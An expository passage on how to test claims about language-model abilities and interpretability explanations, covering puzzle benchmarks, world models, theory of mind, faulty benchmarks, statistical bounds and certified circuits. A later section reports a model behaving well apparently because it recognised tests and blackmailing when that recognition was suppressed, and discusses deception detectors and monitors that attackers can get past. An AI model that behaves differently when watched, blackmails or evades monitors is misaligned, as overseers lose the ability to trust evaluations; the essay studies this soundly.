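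With $N$ disks, the shortest solution has $2^N - 1$ moves, so each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The table assumes that a model needs ten tokens to write each move, and that it has the right method but makes an average of one mistake per thousand moves in carrying it out.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed for the answer | Chance of no slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
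| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Practically zero |

In a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen argued that the models had run out of room for their answers. This is a good explanation for the failures at 15 disks, since the models could write at most about 64,000 tokens, but a poor one for those at eight or ten. Small slips could explain some of those, and also why telling the models the method did not help. But a model that slipped once in a thousand moves would still solve eight disks about three times out of four.

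Lawsen also pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be together. Six or more pairs can't get across in a boat that holds three people, yet the Apple study counted the models' answers to these puzzles as failures. Lawsen later said that he had written the reply as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but this criticism was correct. Unsolvable puzzles don't explain every failure, though, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, a puzzle that has an 11-move solution.

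*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated both experiments with corrections. The models it tested solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. A boat that holds four can take any number of pairs across by repeating one pattern, so the number of pairs is a bad measure of difficulty. The models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could solve the puzzle in stages.

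Lawsen's reply proposed a different test, which asks models for a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi. Models did well with 15 disks. But many textbooks contain such programs, so a model could do just as well by reproducing one it had memorised. A harder version would change a rule, for example by forbidding moves between two of the pegs, and ask for a program that solves the new puzzle.

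Much of the disagreement is about which claim is being tested. The failures on the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi refute the claim that the models of early 2025 could carry out a thousand steps without an error. They are weak evidence against the claim that those models understood the method, because many people who understand it would also make a mistake before the thousandth move.

### Routes without a map

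Researchers sometimes say a model has a world model, meaning an internal picture of how some part of the world works. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested such a claim by training transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models' next turn was nearly always legal, and they usually found a valid route. We would expect these results if the models had learned a map, but also if they had learned which turns usually follow which.

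The researchers tested properties that a map would guarantee. For example, if two routes end at the same junction, the same turns should be possible afterwards. The models often treated such routes differently. A map reconstructed from their directions contained nonexistent streets, some of which would have had to pass over others.

The researchers tested the same claim more directly with detours. A driver with a map is more likely to find another way after a forced turn than one who knows only the usual sequences of turns. When the researchers forced a detour on about 1 per cent of turns, a model's success rate fell from nearly 100 per cent to about two-thirds. A model trained on random journeys instead of efficient ones did much better. It may have learned a better map, or just seen more of the unusual positions that detours lead to. Blocking streets that the random journeys often used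 would help distinguish between these explanations.

A second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), did something similar with planets. A transformer trained on simulated orbits predicted their future positions very accurately. Newton's law explains the orbits by a force

$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its star, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The researchers trained the model a little further to predict the force, then searched for a formula that matched its predictions. If the model had organised what it knew around Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough to bring the law out. The formulas they found looked nothing like it, and they changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

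This is good evidence that the model didn't need the law to predict orbits accurately. It is somewhat weaker evidence that the model learned nothing about forces. The path of a light planet hardly depends on its own mass, so a model could predict orbits very well without inferring $m_1$. That might explain a formula with the wrong mass in it, but not one with the wrong relationship between force and distance. The taxi and orbit results come from transformers trained specifically for those tasks, so they don't apply directly to general-purpose language models.

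### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. A tired speaker can make grammatical mistakes without having forgotten the grammar. The same distinction applies to models, whose performance can understate or overstate their competence.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) included a test on faux pas, in which someone says something awkward without realising it. GPT-4 struggled and LLaMA2 did better than people, but follow-up tests that varied how likely it was that the speaker knew showed that these scores ranked the two models in the wrong order. GPT-4 could make the inference but failed because it was extremely cautious about committing to a conclusion. LLaMA2 seemed to succeed because it tended to assume that people don't know things, which happens to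 give the right answer in a story about a faux pas.

A test's format can also cause failures. Nickel and colleagues required models to answer in a structured form that a program could read, and discarded the answers that didn't comply. This avoids counting a formatting mistake as a mistake about Esther's beliefs, but it can bias the sample if models break the format more often on harder stories.

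Leaked test items cause the opposite error. If a model has seen 30 of 100 questions with their answers, remembers them all and can solve half of the rest, it will score 65 per cent. Rewriting the questions would lower its score to about 50 per cent, which is a fairer estimate of how well it handles new ones. Ullman worried that any published set of alterations would have the same problem, because developers could train models on it. Half of the alterations in the 2026 study had been public for three years, so passing them is weaker evidence of a newer model's ability than it would have been in 2023.

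Testing a model that acts also requires deciding what counts as the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, the code that writes its prompts, calls tools and keeps track of what has happened so far. The harness can matter as much as the model. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover.

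| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard, the same for every provider | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter, with context-management features designed by OpenAI | 99.9% |

The foundation uses the first score to compare models. In a long game, a model can keep only some information in its limited context, and a harness that manages this badly may hide an ability the model has. If that happened here, the second score is closer to Astra's competence. But if the harness does work that we would normally count as part of the ability, such as remembering which moves failed, then the 99.9 per cent score measures the model and harness together.

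One way to find out would be to test a weaker model in the second harness. If it also gains nearly 40 points, the harness's features probably help any model to remember what it has tried. If it gains little, Astra must be contributing something that the weaker model lacks. Whatever the result, the claim that "Astra can solve ARC-AGI-3" is incomplete without the name of the harness. Quoting 62.7 per cent as the most that a system built on Astra could score would also be misleading.

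### What makes a test measure an ability?

All these disputes raise the question of construct validity, the psychologists' term for whether a test measures the ability, or "construct", that it is meant to measure. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of what construct validity requires.

Denny Borsboom's causal account holds that a test is valid only if the ability it measures exists and differences in that ability cause the differences in scores. A theory-of-mind test would therefore be valid only if something inside the model tracks beliefs and produces its answers. Freiesleben thinks this demands too much for language models, because it is unclear what having such an ability would mean for a model beyond behaving in certain ways. Interpretability research could in principle identify the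 cause, but he points out that it has mostly explained narrow behaviours, such as addition or recalling where a place is.

In the inferential account of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, a test's validity depends on whether the evidence justifies the conclusions that people draw from a score. A test might justify using a model to write dialogue but not using it in therapy. Freiesleben accepts that this account avoids difficult questions about what exists inside a model, but he objects that it doesn't explain enough about what the ability is, which is the point in dispute for reasoning or theory of mind.

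He prefers the account that Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. They define an ability by its place in a nomological network, a web of expected relations between abilities and observable results. A researcher who wants to test reasoning would proceed as follows:

1. Specify which tasks make up reasoning, such as continuing sequences and solving syllogisms, and how it should relate to other abilities. One well-supported theory of human abilities predicts that people who reason well also tend to have good working memory. Emotional intelligence, on the other hand, should be unrelated.
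2. Build a test for each task. Its items should represent the task and be new to the model, and its scores should agree with those of other tests of the same task.
3. Combine these into a reasoning score and check the expected relations across many models. The score should rise with working memory but not with emotional intelligence.
4. If the results don't fit, revise the tests or the network.

Passing one kind of false-belief story can't establish that a model has theory of mind. Kosinski argued that if models pass the tests we use on children, either they have theory of mind or the tests don't measure it. Ullman rejects this choice because we know other things about children, including that they learn from far less language than a model does. In terms of likelihood ratios, exposure to thousands of similar stories is a serious rival explanation for a model's success, but hardly one for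 a four-year-old's. The same story can therefore be a hard case for a child and an easy one for a model.

The third step has a weakness when the test-takers are language models, because larger models tend to do better at almost everything. If a researcher compares models with 1 billion to 100 billion weights, scores for reasoning and working memory will probably rise together even if the two abilities are unrelated. This makes the expected correlation easy to find. The expected lack of correlation between reasoning and emotional intelligence is harder to find, but differences in size could make those scores rise together too, even if nothing is wrong with the reasoning test. Comparing models of similar size and training would make both checks more informative.

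Correlations across many models are also weak evidence about any single one. Kosinski's claim was about particular versions of GPT, and Vafa and colleagues' claim was about particular transformers. For such claims, the network has to include predictions about how one model will behave in different situations. For example, a model with a map should be able to handle a detour, and a model that tracks what others believe should use that information when it decides what to do.

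Nickel and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Riemer and others in which language models played Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent who always chose rock. The models could reliably predict the opponent's next move, but they struggled to adapt their own play, although paper would have won every time. Riemer and others call predicting the opponent's move literal theory of mind and adapting to it functional theory of mind. The models would have scored nearly full marks on a test made up only of questions about the opponent's next move.

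## What does a failed test refute, and how many passes are enough?

A model that predicts its opponent will play rock, and then doesn't play paper, seems to lack functional theory of mind. But someone who believes the model has this ability could blame the test. Perhaps the prompt didn't include the goal of winning, or the program that recorded the model's moves misread them. Such objections are sometimes right, so researchers need a way to find out whether a failure counts against the claimed ability or against the test.

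### Where the fault may lie

Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the logician W. V. O. Quine. A claim $C$ predicts a result only in combination with other assumptions, $A_1$ to $A_k$, such as that the instruments work. If the result doesn't occur, all that follows is

$$\text{not}\,(C \text{ and } A_1 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } A_k).$$

At least one of these statements is false, but we can't tell which by logic alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls this holist underdetermination. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* give an example from physics, an experiment on the speed of light in air and water that bore on whether light consists of particles or waves. The experimenters saw only a greenish spot to the right of a whitish one. Without further assumptions,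 we can't infer anything about the speed of light from those spots.

Researchers who study neural networks can easily check many of their assumptions by rerunning the same model with one thing changed. They could do this, for example, if a neuron said to respond to doctors did not activate on "Maria is a doctor".

| Possible fault | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | The neuron responds to men | Try new sentences on which the two readings disagree, such as one about a man who is a baker |
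| Its scope | The neuron responds to "doctor" only as the subject of a sentence | Change one feature at a time: "The doctor is Maria" |
| The measuring method | The researcher recorded the neuron at the wrong word | Record "Carlos is a doctor" in the same way, since the neuron should fire on it under either reading |
| The case | A typing error turned "doctor" into "docter" | Ask someone who hasn't seen the result whether the sentence fits the definition |

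Repeating the test helps with only some of these. Ten failures on separately written sentences are unlikely to come from ten typing errors, but recording at the wrong word could cause all ten. "Carlos is a doctor" is an easy case that doesn't distinguish between the readings, but it is the best check on the method.

### Searching for failures also finds faulty tests

Faulty test cases tend to produce failures, so they are overrepresented among failures, and their share grows as models improve. Suppose a benchmark has 500 sound problems and 25 faulty ones that reject every correct answer. If a model solves half of the sound problems, 25 of its 275 failures come from faulty ones. If a later model solves 95% of the sound problems, faulty ones account for 25 of its 50 failures.

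| Sound problems the model solves | Failures on sound problems | Failures on faulty problems | Share of failures that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 25 | 11% |
| 80% | 100 | 25 | 20% |
| 95% | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 99% | 5 | 25 | 83% |

Something like this happened to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems based on bugs reported and fixed in public software projects. The model gets the bug report and the old code, and its solution must pass hidden tests. Three experts reviewed each candidate problem before the set came out in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described a new audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked the flaws they reported.

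At least 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems, or 82 of them, had serious faults:

- In 35.5 per cent, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem's tests loaded a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a solution that used another name failed.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description didn't ask for. One description mentioned a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.
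- The remaining 5.1 per cent had other faults.

As with the river-crossing puzzles that had no solution, we can learn little about the models' ability from these failures. The 82 faulty problems are 59.4 per cent of those audited but only 16.4 per cent of the full benchmark. The audit didn't cover the 362 problems that o3 usually solved. Some of those could have the opposite fault, tests so lenient that they accept wrong solutions, and reviewing only failures would miss it. Reviewing a random sample of the 362 in the same way would show how common this fault is.

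A model that passes a faulty problem may be relying on something it read in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the parameter had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software, so the model had probably learned about it in training. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions from memory.

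OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, the company later found serious faults in about 30 per cent of that benchmark's 731 public problems too.

### When can a researcher narrow the claim?

Even if the case and the method are sound, a researcher can keep a claim by narrowing its scope. This is reasonable when the narrower claim makes new predictions that could turn out to be false. For example, the feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" did not activate on French text. The narrower label "the English phrase 'living room'" accounts for that failure. It also predicts that the feature will activate when the English phrase appears in a French text, but not when an English text describes a living room without using the phrase.

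Suppose the researcher instead says that the feature detects mentions of living rooms "except in unnatural translations". Unless they define "unnatural", they can use the same exception to explain away any later failure, keeping the label without learning anything more about the feature.

In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and dropped the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. They calculated which part of the sky an unknown planet should be in, and astronomers found Neptune there in 1846. Le Verrier later proposed another planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody found it, and Einstein's theory eventually explained the oddity without one. Both proposals were legitimate because astronomers could check them, even though the second was wrong.

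A narrower claim is also worth less. If a feature detects only the English phrase "living room", a simple text search could do the same job.

### Fresh cases and preregistration

A revised claim needs new test cases because the old ones shaped it. Suppose that a neuron fires on five of ten sentences, and a language model suggests 1,000 properties that might distinguish those five. Suppose also that all the properties are irrelevant, and that each applies to any given sentence half the time. A single property then has a chance of $1/2^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024, of matching the neuron on all ten sentences. If the properties are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

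$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{1024}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.62 .$$

The researcher will therefore probably find an explanation that matches every sentence, even though none of the 1,000 is right. An explanation that matched by luck has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of also matching ten new sentences.

Even with new cases, a researcher could score a false claim on several measures and report only the one it happens to pass. To address this, researchers can preregister the test by publishing a dated plan before they see the results. The plan states the claim, the cases, the measure, the result that would count as a failure and the grounds for discarding a case. For a circuit, it should also name the type of ablation, because zero ablation and resampling can rank the same circuits differently.

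Preregistration doesn't make an easy case hard. Researchers can also cheat on it more easily than in medicine, where a trial takes years and involves many people. An experiment on a small model may take minutes, so a researcher could run it privately and then preregister the result as a prediction. It is safer to have someone else choose the test cases and keep them secret until the researcher has submitted the explanation.

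### A true mechanism or a useful tool

How much a failure matters also depends on what the explanation is for. Some researchers want to know the mechanism a model really uses, while others want tools that work. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from the first aim towards the second. The team now judges its work by "proxy tasks", objective tests on today's models that track progress towards a larger goal, such as detecting deception in future models.

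| Failure | If the aim is the true mechanism | If the aim is a useful tool |
|---|---|---|
| The "living room" feature misses French text | The label is wrong | Harmless in a tool for English, serious in one for many languages |
| A sparse autoencoder can't fully reconstruct the activations | The account of the model is incomplete | It matters only if a task suffers |
| Probes built from features do worse on new kinds of data | The features may not be the model's own concepts | Use a different probe |

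The team applied this standard to its own research on sparse autoencoders. It had spent months improving their reconstruction scores without learning much about whether they would be useful. It had also predicted that probes built from their features would generalize better to new kinds of data, which proved mostly false. The team then made the research a lower priority, although it still considers sparse autoencoders good for discovering things nobody was looking for.

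Google DeepMind takes its main example of success from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Google DeepMind presents this as evidence that partial understanding can be enough.

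But the 8 per cent figure is useful only if the change removed the model's suspicion and didn't cause the bad behaviour in some other way. The post acknowledges that such side effects are hard to rule out. It also mentions other directions that stopped the model from saying it was in a test but didn't make it blackmail anyone. A good control is to subtract unrelated directions of the same size and check that the blackmail rate stays near zero. So people who only want a tool sometimes also need hard cases that test the mechanism.

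*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging interpretability tools by whether a chosen measure improves. Google DeepMind's team recognises part of the danger. Its example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects instead that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from small improvements.

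The two camps are closer on testing than this dispute suggests, because the team counts a falsifiable prediction about a model's behaviour as a proxy task. It also lets researchers choose the task after forming their hypothesis. The test can still be fair if they choose the task before they know the result.

The camps disagree more about passed tests than failed ones. Someone who knows the true mechanism can predict what a model will do on inputs nobody has tried. If all they have is a tool that has worked so far, they have to ask how much its past successes prove.

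### What 300 passes show

Let $f$ be the share of inputs on which a claim fails. The chance that it passes $n$ independent cases in a row is $(1-f)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on $f$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from 2.996. After ten passes, the failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. The bound falls to about 1 per cent after 300 passes and about 0.1 per cent after 3,000. A single failure among 300 cases would refute a claim that an explanation holds for every input, but it raises the bound only from 1 to about 1.6 per cent, so a claim about how often the explanation holds could still be correct.

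The cases have to be independent, so 300 passes on prompts that differ only in the names may be worth little more than one.

Many explanations don't simply pass or fail. A circuit's output differs from the model's by some amount on every prompt, and a researcher may want to know how large the difference is on all but the worst 5 per cent. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso worked out how many prompts this takes. Let $x_p$ be the true value below which a share $p$ of the differences fall. The researcher measures $n$ independent prompts, sorts the results and takes the $k$-th smallest, where $k = \lceil (p+\varepsilon)n \rceil$ and $\varepsilon$ is a safety margin. Then

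$$\Pr(k\text{-th smallest result} \ge x_p) = F(k-1;\, n,\, p),$$

where $F$ is the chance of at most $k-1$ successes in $n$ tries that each succeed with probability $p$. The result is too low only if at least $k$ prompts happen to fall below $x_p$, which the margin makes unlikely.

To bound the 95th percentile with 95 per cent confidence and a margin of 0.01, the researcher needs 1,282 prompts. The bound is the 1,231st smallest result, with 51 results above it. If that result is a KL divergence of 6, the researcher can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 5 per cent of such prompts exceed 6. With a margin of 0.04, the researcher needs only 59 prompts, but the bound is the largest of the 59 results and may be much higher than necessary. This is the $3/n$ rule again, since $0.95^{59} \approx 0.05$.

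The search for the worst inputs to published circuits used a million pairs, but they reused the same prompts, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso count them as only 1,000 independent samples. At a margin of 0.01, that many samples give about 92 per cent confidence in the bound on the 95th percentile.

### Inputs from elsewhere

Both bounds assume that future inputs come from the same source as the test cases. The IOI prompts in that search used only eight different objects, so even a million independent prompts would not have tested the circuits on a ninth. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso expect the circuits to do worse on unfamiliar inputs, and ask, as an example, what would happen if Mary had secret plans to give an atomic bomb.

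A small share of inputs of untested kinds can make the bound useless. Suppose that a claim fails on 1 per cent of prompts of the kinds tested and on half of all other prompts. If one user prompt in ten is of an untested kind, the overall failure rate is $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 5.9$ per cent. Researchers can reduce this risk by listing the kinds of input they expect and testing each separately, but each kind then needs its own 300 passes for a bound of 1 per cent.

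Attackers are a worse problem because they don't have to sample inputs at random. A monitoring tool that misses one prompt in a thousand has a 74 per cent chance of passing 300 random tests. An attacker who tries 3,000 random prompts has about a 95 per cent chance of finding one that the tool misses, and one who searches intelligently will need fewer. Either attacker can then keep reusing the prompt that worked.

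Researchers can run such a search themselves. If it finds no exceptions, they still don't know the failure rate, because a different search or more effort might have found some. They can judge how informative the result is by planting a known weakness in a copy of the model and checking whether the search finds it.

### Proving a minimum accuracy

A proof can cover every input without testing each one. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. On average, the 151 models they trained were right on 99.92 per cent of these inputs.

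The explanation is that the attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. To turn this into a proof, the researchers assume that everything the explanation leaves out takes whatever values would do the most harm, a method they call pessimal ablation.

The explanation saves work because it shows which inputs the proof can skip. For the input (5, 20, 60, 11), the model's attention is a mixture of its attention on simpler inputs such as (5, 5, 60, 11) and (20, 20, 60, 11). If the model is right on all the relevant simpler inputs, it must also be right on the original. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

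| Proof | How it uses the explanation | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Not at all: it runs every input | 99.92% | About 140 trillion |
| Cubic | To skip all but the simpler inputs | 95.31% | About 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | Also to simplify the calculations inside the model | 70.2% | About 2 million |

A model can perform well even when its guarantee is low. The third proof guarantees only 70.2 per cent accuracy for models that are nearly always right, partly because the explanation ignores small effects. Proofs that treated attention as depending on a single quantity gave higher guarantees for models in which this was closer to the truth, even when the proofs were equally long. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs for grading the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation.

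But the grade also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. Without one mathematical trick for adding up errors, the third guarantee falls from 70.2 to 34.9 per cent. A weak guarantee may therefore be due to either the explanation or the proof, which is the Duhem–Quine problem again.

A guarantee of average accuracy doesn't stop an adversary either. A model with a guaranteed accuracy of at least 95.31 per cent could still be wrong on up to about 790,000 inputs. Only a guarantee of 100 per cent, or one that covers the particular inputs an adversary could use, would rule out an attack.

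The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger models is that small errors add up. Gross and colleagues tried simplifying several of the model's matrices separately. Each simplification introduced a small error, but the worst-case total was far larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. Their models had one layer, one attention head and no blocks of neurons, while a language model has many layers in which such errors could combine. Gross and colleagues suggest that future proofs might have to assume typical errors instead of the worst ones, which would sacrifice some of the certainty that makes a proof attractive.

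### Certifying what belongs in a circuit

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a different guarantee, which works on larger networks. It concerns whether a method would still put the same parts in a circuit if the researcher had used slightly different examples. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Delete each example with a probability of, say, 60 per cent, and search for a circuit using the rest. Repeat this 1,000 times.
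2. Keep a part if it appears in more than 95 per cent of the circuits, and reject it if it is absent from more than 95 per cent.
3. Make no decision about the other parts, and leave them out.

This gives a guarantee because changing one example can affect only the searches that kept it, which are 40 per cent of the total. A part that appeared in more than 95 per cent of the circuits must therefore still appear in more than 55 per cent, which is a majority. Two changes could affect up to 64 per cent of the searches, so the guarantee would fail. In general, for a threshold $\tau$ and a deletion probability $q$, the guarantee covers $r$ changes as long as $q^r \ge 1.5 - \tau$. It holds with 99.9 per cent confidence rather than certainty, because 1,000 repetitions only estimate the true shares.

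With these settings, the certificate covers a single added, removed or replaced example. Anani and colleagues report certificates for up to 59 changes on larger datasets. By the same formula, certifying 59 changes requires deleting at least 98.8 per cent of the examples each time, so the search needs a large dataset. Reusing stored calculations keeps the running time to about 2.4 times that of a single search.

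The certificate doesn't show that the circuit describes the model, because a method that always chose the same wrong parts would get a perfect certificate. Anani and colleagues also found that certified circuits were usually smaller than ordinary ones and at least as accurate. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that image classifiers often get wrong, certified circuits from one network identified 94 per cent of the objects, compared with 7 per cent for the full network.

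That result counts against the circuits as explanations, because a faithful circuit would also reproduce the network's mistakes. Each circuit was also scored only on pictures of its own object, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100 per cent. Testing it on photographs of things that look like crocodiles, such as lizards and logs, could reveal this flaw.

A third kind of certificate covers faithfulness itself. Anani and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Hadad and others certified that a fixed circuit stays faithful when the input changes slightly. This is closer to what most people want from an explanation, but so far the method works only on small networks and simple images, like handwritten digits and road signs.
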